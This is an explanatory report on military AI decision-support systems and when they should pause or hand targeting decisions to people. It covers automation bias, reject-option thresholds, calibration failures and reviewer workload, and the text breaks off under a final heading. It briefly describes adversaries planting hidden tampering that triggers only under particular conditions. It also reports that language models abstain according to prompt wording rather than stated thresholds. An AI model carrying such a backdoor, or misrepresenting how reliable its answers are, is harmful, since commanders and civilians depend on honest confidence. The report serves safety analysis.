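# Automated pauses and handovers in military decision support, and the problem of automation bias

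## Military decision aids, automation bias and the ways a system can halt

A military AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action, while the decision formally stays with a person. Armed forces use these systems to sort drone footage and intercepted communications, rank possible targets and match weapons to them. Because the output is sometimes wrong, designers and commanders can set conditions under which the process stops, slows down or passes to a person. A commander who waits during a pause or handover may lose a fleeing target or leave troops under fire, but acting without waiting may lead to a wrongful action, meaning the use of force against a person or object that should not have been attacked.

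Humans are also a source of error. They tend to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. If the person taking over simply accepts the machine's answer, the handover delays the decision without preventing any errors.

### What the systems do

Computerised decision aids are decades old. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always gives the same answer for the same input. Newer systems use machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in large sets of examples, and it is often hard to trace how they reach their outputs. Some organise past data, some forecast what an adversary will do, and some recommend a course of action. Nadibaidze and colleagues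 are wary of the word "support" because a system can weaken the human role in a decision as well as strengthen it.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, define an AI-DSS by six functions. It takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates the steps that carry out a decision, shares its picture of events with other users, and exchanges data directly with other military systems. Their main example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. In 2022, an Army corps used it to do the targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Twenty people have far fewer chances to notice that something looks wrong, though not all of the 2,000 were checking the work.

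By early 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that directs operations in a region or field) had licences for Maven, and US forces reportedly relied on it in that year's war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a Pentagon memo outlining plans to make Maven a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding.

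### From sensor to strike

Suppose that a drone photographs a warehouse at the edge of a town. The case is invented. Its route follows a worked example by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, together with the formal steps in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. (The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) records a new edition of that manual on 1 May 2026, with added requirements on civilian harm; the steps come from the edition before it.)

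The photograph enters a database that already holds an intercepted call about ammunition and a three-year-old entry listing the building as a military store. The software could halt here by refusing any record past a certain age until someone renews it. Next, the AI-DSS combines the material and puts the warehouse on a ranked list, with its sources, an estimate of harm to nearby civilians and a confidence score, which is the system's own figure for how likely its output is to be right. The system could instead decline to rank the warehouse and hand that single case to a person, which is called a referral.

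After picking the warehouse, a targeting analyst asks the system for strike options, and it pairs available aircraft with suitable munitions. A procedure could require the analyst to open the photograph and the intercept before any options appear. The target then goes through checks that do not depend on AI. In Air Force doctrine, vetting means assessing the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, and validation means checking whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the commander's guidance. Staff also keep lists of objects that forces must not strike. Each check is a natural place to stop. Validation also covers the consequences of stopping, since the manual's questions include whether an attack is feasible at this time and what would follow from not attacking. Targets that pass go on to nomination, where staff rank the proposals from all parts of the force.

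Finally, a commander approves or rejects the strike with advice from a military lawyer. After approval, Maven can automatically send the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit, so the AI-DSS could hold the order back only before sending it. After that, a halt depends on the crew, who can call off the attack until they release the weapon.

How much any of these halts disrupts an operation depends on the time available. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about early enough to put into a scheduled plan, and dynamic targeting deals with those identified too late for that. The US air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day's flights, takes 72 hours. An hour spent checking the warehouse makes little difference to that schedule unless it causes the target to miss the day's list. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the target is about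 to move, so even a few minutes' delay matters. The analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already in place, but the available munition has a larger blast radius, so the commander must weigh the target's escape against greater harm to civilians.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want AI to shorten the 72-hour cycle as well. Faster software could leave more of those hours for checking, but a command that uses all the time saved to strike earlier will have less time for a halt.

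### How decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

Unlike an AI-DSS, which can only recommend the warehouse as a target, an autonomous weapon can attack it. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person watches and can override. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator must first select the target or a specific group of targets.

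Writers on the subject often distinguish a person "in the loop", who must approve each action, from a person "on the loop", who can only intervene to stop one. The same hardware can be operated either way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission alone, although operators reportedly run it so that a person makes the final decision on each attack. The difference matters in a handover if the operator is distracted, because an attack will not happen without approval from a person in the loop but will go ahead unless a person on the loop stops it.

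US policy does not require a human in the loop, contrary to what many people believe, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. Its scope, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, is the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence and ranks targets, on the presumption that a human who formally makes the decision has kept their judgment intact.

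The gap has drawn attention in Washington. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a House draft of the annual defence bill that would require guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions to use force. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that allows a larger role for AI, according to internal documents that Bloomberg saw. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises those documents.

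### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated trust

Automation bias often begins when people stop checking a system's output. For example, an analyst who used to compare every marked vehicle with a second image stops after a week without mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that can follow. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when an officer fires on a fuel lorry that the software has labelled a rocket launcher, although the video shows a hose and a pump. An omission error is failing to act because the aid raised no alert, as when a radar operator sees a fast object approaching the base but waits for an alarm, which does not sound.

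Automation bias can occur without AI. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office scandal, in which managers trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial contrary evidence and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. They trace the bias to the user's experience and self-confidence, the system's design, and the organisation's rules and training. Time pressure, workload and stress can make it worse or, in some circumstances, milder.

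People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting or discounting an aid's advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, a captain whose aid once mistook a tractor for a tank might ignore its next ten warnings, even though nine of them are right. Training that only makes officers suspicious would therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

A commander wants calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches the aid's accuracy in the kind of case at hand. For example, an officer with calibrated trust accepts the software's vehicle labels in open desert, where 95 in 100 have been right, but checks every label in towns, where 60 in 100 have been right. The term also applies to confidence scores, which are well calibrated if outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Even a careful officer who takes badly calibrated scores at face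 value will trust the system too much or too little.

### Responses and triggers

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that makes the system or procedure pause, slow down, escalate or abort. In the warehouse case, a pause might mean holding the strike for twenty minutes while a drone makes another pass. A pause needs a rule for what happens when the time runs out. If the strike proceeds by default, the pause has only delayed it, but if the strike lapses, someone has to decide afresh. Slowing down means capping the number of targets an hour or adding a second reader. Escalating means passing the decision to a person or to a higher level of command, and is different from conflict escalation, which is the growth of a war. Aborting cancels the strike, and the warehouse has to start the whole route again.

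Several kinds of signal can set off these responses, and each has a blind spot.

| Signal | In the warehouse case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The score falls below 80% | A system that is wrong and sure of itself |
| Unfamiliar input | The roof is under snow, and the training images came from a desert | A change that the detector does not measure |
| Stale data | The database entry is three years old | A recent entry that was wrong from the start |
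| Disagreement between sources | The entry lists ammunition, but vans leave every morning with bread | Sources that all repeat one mistake |
| High stakes | A clinic stands next door | A wrong target with nothing sensitive nearby |

The unfamiliar-input signal is well justified. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and combat data are scarce. It adds that no system can remove the uncertainty from some questions, such as what the enemy will do next. A low-confidence trigger could fire so often on such questions that staff learn to click past it.

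A deeper weakness of the confidence score is that it comes from the system under suspicion. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list ways an adversary could corrupt an AI-DSS, including false sensor data and hidden tampering that takes effect only under particular conditions. A corrupted system may well report high confidence. This is a reason to add a trust score, which is computed separately from the system's confidence and rates how far an output or its inputs can be relied on in a particular case. The warehouse might get a confidence score of 94% but a low trust score because the entry is old and the sources conflict.

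High stakes change how much doubt a commander can accept but, unlike the other signals, are not evidence of error. A threshold formula can express the trade-off between stakes and doubt exactly. Air Force doctrine already uses high stakes as a trigger for review. "Sensitive" targets, those whose expected effects on civilians, property or the environment exceed set limits, go to national authorities however good the identification.

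### Whether the person can judge independently and in time

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools could cut processes that take hours or even days to seconds. These two promises are in tension. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

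More time would not be enough unless reviewers could also check the system's conclusions independently. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe the worry that commanders will become "rubber stamps", and they note that several linked systems may contribute to one decision, so the person at the end sees conclusions built on earlier conclusions. In the commentary *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel, warns that reviewers may confirm the model's logic when they should challenge it. The shared database is useful for coordination, but it makes independent review harder. If the three-year-old entry misled the software, it can also mislead a reviewer who consults it. A fresh drone pass or a call to someone who knows the town would provide independent evidence.

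An alert also doesn't guarantee that anyone takes over. Kahn and colleagues recount the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver was watching a film and had ignored several prompts to keep his hands on the wheel. The prompts worked as designed but the handover failed, though a car is a poor model of a command post, where reviewers have training and colleagues.

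A hypothetical example shows how much the outcome depends on the reviewer. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that a trigger refers 30 of the 100 to an officer, including 8 of the wrong ones. An officer who goes back to the sources and catches 6 of the 8 reduces the wrongful actions from 10 to 4, but may also reject a few sound targets. If the officer approves everything, all 10 wrongful actions go ahead. At ten minutes a case, the careful review takes five hours. If the command allows one hour, the officer has two minutes per case, which is enough time to reread the software's summary but not to send the drone back.

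## Calculating when a system should stop and hand over

A classifier is software that sorts inputs into categories, such as "hostile" and "not hostile". Engineers call a classifier's ability to make referrals the reject option. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the rule for the best possible trade-off between errors and referred cases. Under this rule, a system should decide for itself only when the expected loss from an error (the loss multiplied by the probability of the error) is less than the loss from a referral.

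### Chow's rule with unequal errors

Suppose that an AI-DSS tracks an object near a base and can recommend engaging it, dismiss it, or refer it to an officer. Let p be a well-calibrated probability that the object is hostile. On an invented scale, a wrongful engagement has a loss of 100, a missed threat 20 and a referral 4. Assume that staff carry out whatever the system recommends.

Engaging is a mistake only if the object is not hostile, so its expected loss is 100 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the object is hostile. Dismissing is a mistake only if the object is hostile, so its expected loss is 20 × p. A referral has a loss of 4, so engaging is better than referring when 100 × (1 − p) < 4, or p > 0.96, and dismissing is better than referring when 20 × p < 4, or p < 0.20. Between the two thresholds, the system should refer. At p = 0.70, for example, the expected loss is 30 for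 engaging and 14 for dismissing, so referring lowers it by 10 compared with dismissing.

If a referral costs 10, the band of referred cases shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.90. If it costs more than about 16.7, the band vanishes. Engaging and dismissing have equal expected costs of about 16.7 at p = 0.83, and at any other p, one of them costs less. A referral that costs more than 16.7 is therefore always worse than the better of the two, so the system should engage when p is above 0.83 and dismiss when it is below.

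So a high penalty on referrals makes the system more likely to attack. The threshold for engagement falls from 0.96 to 0.83 although nothing about the target has changed, and at 0.83 one engagement in six is wrongful.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) sets out how the same reasoning works for any number of categories and any set of costs. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected cost, and refers the case if that cost exceeds the cost of a referral. It doesn't need an exact probability to do this. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the threshold is 0.80, so it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

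Weighing the harm from errors against the delay from referrals is harder. A staff can count the minutes a referral takes, but it has no agreed way to compare them with civilian deaths. Franc and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this comparison. A commander can cap the average harm from errors among the cases the system decides, and let it decide as many as possible under that cap. Or the commander can fix the share of cases the system must decide and minimize errors among them. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends limiting referrals where the bottleneck is how fast people can process them.

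Franc and colleagues prove that all these approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, a threshold on expected cost. A commander who allows 100 referrals a day has therefore implicitly set a cost for each referral. If those 100 referrals cover only the cases between 0.50 and 0.90, the implied cost is 10, and the commander has accepted that up to one in ten engagements at the upper threshold will be wrongful.

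### Delay and the reviewer's own mistakes

The expected loss from a referral is the loss from waiting plus the loss from the reviewing officer's mistakes. Suppose that waiting adds a loss of 1, and that the officer wrongly approves a tenth of the harmless objects and wrongly rejects a tenth of the hostile ones. If p is the probability that the object is hostile, the expected loss from a referral is 1 + 10 × (1 − p) + 2 × p. At p = 0.83, where the expected loss without a referral is highest, a referral reduces it from 16.7 to 4.3.

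If the officer instead always repeats the machine's best guess, the review reproduces exactly the errors the machine would have made, so a referral costs the machine's expected error plus 1 for the wait. That is worse than no referral at every value of p, however short the wait, so Chow's rule would never send a case to such an officer. If the officer repeats the machine's guess nine times in ten and judges carefully the tenth time, a referral at p = 0.83 saves only 0.3 instead of 12.3.

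Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure how much of a decision is the person's own. Their formula is H(X|Y) / H(X), where X is the person's choice, Y is the machine's output and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The numerator is the uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once an observer knows the machine's output. If the output determines every choice, no uncertainty remains and the person's responsibility is 0. If a machine recommends approval half the time and a reviewer follows 90% of its recommendations to approve and 90% of its recommendations to reject, the reviewer's responsibility is 0.47.

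A high score does not guarantee good judgment, because an officer who decided by tossing a coin would also score 1. But in two laboratory experiments, the formula predicted well how much people contributed to a classification task. Douer and Meyer conclude that when a system is far better than its user, the user's share will be small whatever their formal role.

The harm from waiting also depends on what the object is. A ten-minute wait harms nobody if the object is a fuel lorry, but a rocket launcher may fire in that time. Suppose that a referral always carries a loss of 1 in staff time, and that the delay adds a further 4 only when the object is hostile. With a reviewer who makes no mistakes, the expected loss from a referral is 1 + 4 × p. The threshold for dismissal drops from 0.20 to 0.06, because waiting is unlikely to do harm when the object is probably harmless. The threshold for engagement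 hardly changes.

| Cost of a referral | Dismiss below | Engage above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in every case | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 1 for the wait, and the reviewer errs in a tenth of cases | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| The same, but the reviewer echoes the machine nine times in ten | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 1 for the wait, and the reviewer always echoes the machine | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 in staff time, plus 4 if the object is hostile | 0.06 | 0.95 |
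| 1 in staff time, plus 18 if the object is hostile | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The last row describes a case like an incoming missile, where a delay is almost as bad as missing the threat. Once the penalty for delay reaches about 19, no case is worth referring. A warehouse will still be there tomorrow, so a delay does almost no harm even if the target is genuine, and by the same formula nearly every case that the staff have time to read is worth referring.

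### Learning to defer

Officers are better at some cases than at others, and Chow's rule ignores this if it applies the same penalty to every referral. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method they call learning to defer. They train the model and its referral rule on the combined result of model and person, so that the system learns to refer the cases that the person is likely to handle better. They prove that the ordinary reject option is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case.

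Their example is a program that detects melanoma but performs badly on tumours without pigment. Under the reject option, the program would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide even when its confidence is low.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the exact rule for deferring when all errors are equally bad. The system defers if the expert is at least as likely to be right about the case as the probability the system assigns to its own best answer. If an AI-DSS assigns a 75% probability to a vehicle in a town being a lorry, it should keep the case when the available officer gets 65% of such pictures right. It should refer the case when the officer can telephone someone in the town and is right 95% of the time. The paper allows for this kind of extra information and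 for a penalty for consulting the expert. A reviewer who echoes the model is right exactly as often as the model, so with any penalty the system should not defer to that reviewer.

They also show why building the classifier first and adding the referral rule later can be a mistake. In their constructed example, the data contain two groups and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained alone on both groups fits neither well. A model trained together with its referral rule refers the larger group to the expert and becomes good at classifying the smaller one. An AI-DSS built this way might refer cases in towns to its officers and specialise in those in open desert.

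The method needs records of what people decided and what the right answer was. Madras and colleagues found real decisions so hard to obtain that they simulated the decision-makers. Armed forces would have even more difficulty getting these records, because often nobody finds out whether a vehicle dismissed as harmless was hostile. They could collect records in exercises, where the truth is known, but an officer's accuracy in an exercise may be a poor guide to their accuracy after a night under fire.

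### A trust score based on distance

All these rules require a probability, and the obvious source is the classifier's own confidence score. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate check built from the training examples. Each example is a point in a space where similar inputs lie close together. The method can first discard the most isolated points in each category, which may be mislabelled or atypical. The trust score for a new case is its distance to the nearest remaining point in any other category, divided by its distance to the nearest remaining point in the predicted category.

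Suppose the software labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher. If the nearest known launcher is 2 units away and the nearest example of anything else, a fuel lorry, is 6 units away, the trust score is 3. If the distances are reversed, the score is 0.33, which is a warning that the label may be wrong.

On five standard datasets with fairly few measurements per case, the trust score identified both right and wrong answers better than the classifier's own confidence did, though its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On images, which contain far more measurements, Jiang and colleagues found little or no improvement, and they call the result on a set of small photographs in 100 categories essentially negative. This is a serious limitation for target recognition, which relies heavily on images.

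Another weakness of the formula is that, as a ratio, it ignores how large the distances are. A vehicle of an unfamiliar type might lie 60 units from the nearest launcher and 180 from the nearest lorry. Its trust score would again be 3, though it resembles nothing in the training data. A trigger based on this score would need a second test for the distance itself.

### How calibration fails on unfamiliar inputs

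*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for declining a case. In ambiguity rejection, the input resembles examples from more than one category. In novelty rejection, the input comes from a region where the system had little or no training data. A system's estimated probability that a target is hostile reflects ambiguity, but it can be high or low when the input is unlike the training data. Novel inputs are common in war. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that identifies targets in radar images, lists new types of target, unseen imaging conditions and electronic jamming among the problems such software must handle.

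An Air Force experiment shows how large the error can be. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes a missile-recognition program that was given images from a different sensor angle. It was right about 25% of the time but was 90% confident. In the worked example, a referral cost of 12 sets the threshold for engagement at 0.88, so a system with p = 0.90 would engage, at a calculated expected cost of 10. With a true probability of 0.25, the real expected cost of engaging is 75, while dismissing the object would have cost 5. Simpson, the official who described the experiment, blamed the wrong training data and not the algorithm, but the trigger would have failed in either case.

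Chow's rule loses its guarantee even when the errors in the estimated probabilities are much smaller. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between misclassifications and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. This can help when a system is regularly too sure of one label, but not when an input belongs to a category the system doesn't have.

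A classifier with a fixed list of categories has to divide 100% of its confidence among them, so a high score means only that one category fits better than the others. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested this with photographs of aircraft. They trained classifiers on 50 types and then showed them 50 others. An older image-recognition network accepted as a known type 48% of the unfamiliar aircraft for which its confidence was at least 90%. A stronger, more recent network accepted 87%, even though it was much better at naming the types it was trained on. Upgrading the software may therefore make this failure worse.

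Chen and colleagues propose checking whether the predicted type has enough evidence of its own, including how close the new picture lies to known examples of that type. This cut the 87% to 7%. But at that setting the system also rejected about 70% of the aircraft it knew, compared with 48% before. A command using that setting would have to review most of its ordinary traffic.

Systems can also misjudge familiar objects when the weather changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image-recognition networks on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud and other disturbances. All 16 performed worse as the disturbances grew. On two of the datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in clear pictures was about 2 percentage points, both for networks trained on overhead imagery and for those trained on everyday photographs. Under fairly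 heavy cloud, the gap grew to 44 points for the networks trained on overhead imagery and 25 for the others.

At the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the systems declined almost nothing because their confidence stayed high. A low-confidence trigger would hardly ever have fired. Temperature scaling, the usual fix, did not solve the problem. It adjusts every score by one factor chosen on familiar data. Another method roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy under severe cloud but tripled it in clear weather. Buyers are unlikely to learn of such problems from the literature, since Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on networks of this type and found none that reported a measure of calibration.

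However, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image classifiers stay much better calibrated than older ones when pictures are corrupted or come from a new setting. The recent ones tend to be slightly underconfident on familiar images and shift only a little towards overconfidence on unfamiliar ones. That study used general image benchmarks, so the results of Lehmann and colleagues are a closer match for a drone or satellite feed. A command can find out whether its own system stays well calibrated only by testing it with the sensors it expects to use and in the weather it expects to meet.

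### Telling a language model when to abstain

If an AI-DSS uses a language model to summarise intelligence or answer questions, its designers might write the threshold into the model's instructions, for example by telling it to answer only if it is more than 90% sure. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this approach with general-knowledge questions on 12 versions of small open models. The instructions included a scoring rule equivalent to Chow's, in which a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer nothing, and an abstention a stated amount. A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right was above that amount.

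Adding one line that told the models to reply with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 then changed that rate by less than one percentage point, and in the wrong direction. The abstentions therefore depended on the wording of the prompt, with almost no effect from the threshold. An officer who saw the system decline nine questions in ten might well assume that it was applying its threshold strictly.

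Larger models do better. Moon recounts an earlier study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than a model that never answered. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured a similar partial response in Gemma 27B, a mid-sized open model. The model's confidence predicted when it would abstain, but carried only about two-thirds of the proper weight against the threshold in its instructions.

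A safer design takes a confidence estimate from the model and uses ordinary software to apply the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't make the system answer more questions. But the estimate still has to be accurate. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the external threshold did worse at 0.75 than the simple line about abstaining.

### The reviewers' workload

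Suppose an AI-DSS makes 1,000 recommendations a day and refers 10% of them to an officer, who spends five minutes on each. The 100 referrals take eight hours and twenty minutes, more than a full shift for one officer without a break. If a change in the weather doubles the referral rate, the command needs two officers. The method that Chen and colleagues tested on aircraft rejected 70% of familiar cases. At that rate, 1,000 familiar objects would take 58 hours to review.

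Averages also don't show the effect of a rush. If 60 of the 100 referrals arrive within one hour, a single officer needs five hours to clear them, and the last case waits about four hours.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculated how the threshold for referring a case to an expert should change with the length of the queue. They assign separate penalties to each expert review, each period that a case waits and each wrong answer that the system lets through. The system refers a case when the expected penalty for error exceeds the full penalty for adding it to the queue, including the extra waiting it causes for later cases. With one review per period, clearing a queue of 10 involves 55 units of waiting in total and a queue of 11 involves 66, so the eleventh case adds 11. As the backlog grows, the system refers only the more doubtful cases, and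 when the queue is full it refers none. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account mattered most when experts were slow.

The rule is sensible for a help desk but could be dangerous in targeting, because Saketos and colleagues assume that a case nobody reviews gets the machine's answer. In the worked example, a backlog that pushes the cost of a referral above 16.7 leaves the system recommending attacks at p = 0.84. Cases would then get the least review when fighting is heaviest. A command can avoid this by making the strike lapse when the queue is full, or by slowing new recommendations. Either choice means more missed threats but fewer wrongful engagements.

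Reviewers also tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical load was 50. They built a system that tracks the reviewer's workload and sends fewer cases as accuracy declines. In one of their assumed curves, a reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% and then falls towards 70%. Their system beat methods that assume the reviewer's accuracy is constant, but the reviewers were simulated, so the size of the benefit for real officers is unknown. Here too, the system relieves the reviewer by deciding more cases itself, whereas a command post can also bring in a fresh officer.

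### False alarms and ignored referrals

A reviewer with enough time may still stop paying attention if most alerts are false. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) compared drone detectors that use one camera with detectors that combine visible light and infrared. In the test data, the visible-light camera recognised 94% of the scenes without a drone. The combined detectors recognised only 69%, although their confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

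Suppose 10 of 1,000 scenes contain a drone and each kind of detector catches 9 of them. The single camera raises about 55 false alarms, so 14% of its alerts are real. The combined detector raises about 304 false alarms, so 3% of its alerts are real.

An operator who takes the second detector's alerts less seriously is being rational. In signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgments and the one Douer and Meyer use, the evidence a person should require before acting depends on the odds that the alert is false and on how bad each of the two errors would be. If the errors are as bad as before, an operator should want between five and six times as much supporting evidence for an alert from the combined detector. The danger is that operators will stop gathering that evidence. Someone who dismisses 30 false alerts for every real one may start dismissing alerts without opening them,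 and would then dismiss the real one too.

The same happens with referrals. If the machine's suggestion was right in 98 of the last 100 referred cases, approving the next one unread will usually be correct. The handover then produces a reviewer who just repeats the machine's suggestion, and referring cases to that reviewer has no benefit. Raising the threshold for engagement as a precaution can cause this, because the referrals it adds are the ones in which the machine is most often right.

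Referrals can also cause algorithm aversion, because the reviewing officer sees only the cases in which the system is unsure. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) had people check a classifier's labels on 25 images and then measured how much they trusted the classifier. Participants who saw only high-confidence images changed fewer labels and trusted the system more afterwards. The choice of images mattered more than how the screen displayed uncertainty. The paper also cites research showing that people lose more trust after a bad recommendation than they gain after a good one.

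A command could mix some randomly chosen high-confidence cases into the queue. This would give the officers a fairer picture of the system and let them review some of its confident errors, which a low-confidence trigger never refers. Saketos and colleagues describe a related problem: a system gets feedback only on the cases it refers, so it can remain overconfident about the rest. Reviewing twenty high-confidence cases a day would add 100 minutes to the 500.

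## The cockpit and clinic experiments on automation bias

In the 1990s, psychologists began using simulated flights to measure how often people follow a machine's mistakes. Medical researchers later ran similar tests with doctors and nurses.

### Students and pilots in simulated flights

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the procedure. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. If the student missed a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. The aid announced markers and red gauges and gave the student instructions for responding. The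 experimenters told the students that the gauges and map, unlike the aid, were always right.

Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, an omission error rate of 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, a commission error rate of 65%, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

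Students who had the aid still got more of the 100 events right, averaging 88.7 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about 6 fewer among the 12 that it got wrong. The students would have done less harm without the aid if a mistake on one of those 12 was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the 88. In the worked example of Chow's rule, a wrongful engagement is treated as five times as harmful as a missed threat. A better average score is therefore poor evidence that an aid makes targeting safer.

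The students followed most of the aid's mistakes even though they didn't think it was infallible. On average they estimated that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A survey of how far officers trust their software may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. The aid didn't free up much attention. Students who had it steered no better than those who didn't, and found the work just as hard. Those who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges and map to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

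Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

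Reports of pilots' error rates conflict, though. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis with a systematic review, lists a 1997 study by Mosier's group with 55% omission errors and no commission errors. The absence of commission errors is hard to reconcile with the engine fire result.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. After a wrongful strike, an officer could likewise sincerely report having seen evidence that confirmed the target when there was none, so investigators would need a record of what was on the screen.

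### Wrong advice in the clinic

Goddard combined four medical studies that compared people who received wrong computer advice with people who received none. In three of them, clinicians read electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten medication orders. The wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

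Clinicians made the wrong decision 54% of the time with the bad advice and 42% of the time without it. So most of those who agreed with the computer's mistake would probably have made it anyway, because the cases were hard. The students in the flight simulator almost never made these mistakes unaided, which is one reason the effect looks so much larger there. An armed force would overstate automation bias if it counted every approval of a wrong target as an example, so it would need to know how often its analysts make the same mistake without the software.

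Another method is to record each person's answer before and after the advice. Goddard found four such studies, in which people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one, they switched from wrong to right in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%. In another, clinicians' accuracy rose from 29% to 50% with the system, even though 7% of the answers changed from right to wrong. These rates may be low partly because people who have already given an answer have a reason to stick to it, whereas an officer who sees the machine's recommendation first has no earlier answer to defend.

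Automation bias also affects real patients. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

### Attention and the effort of checking

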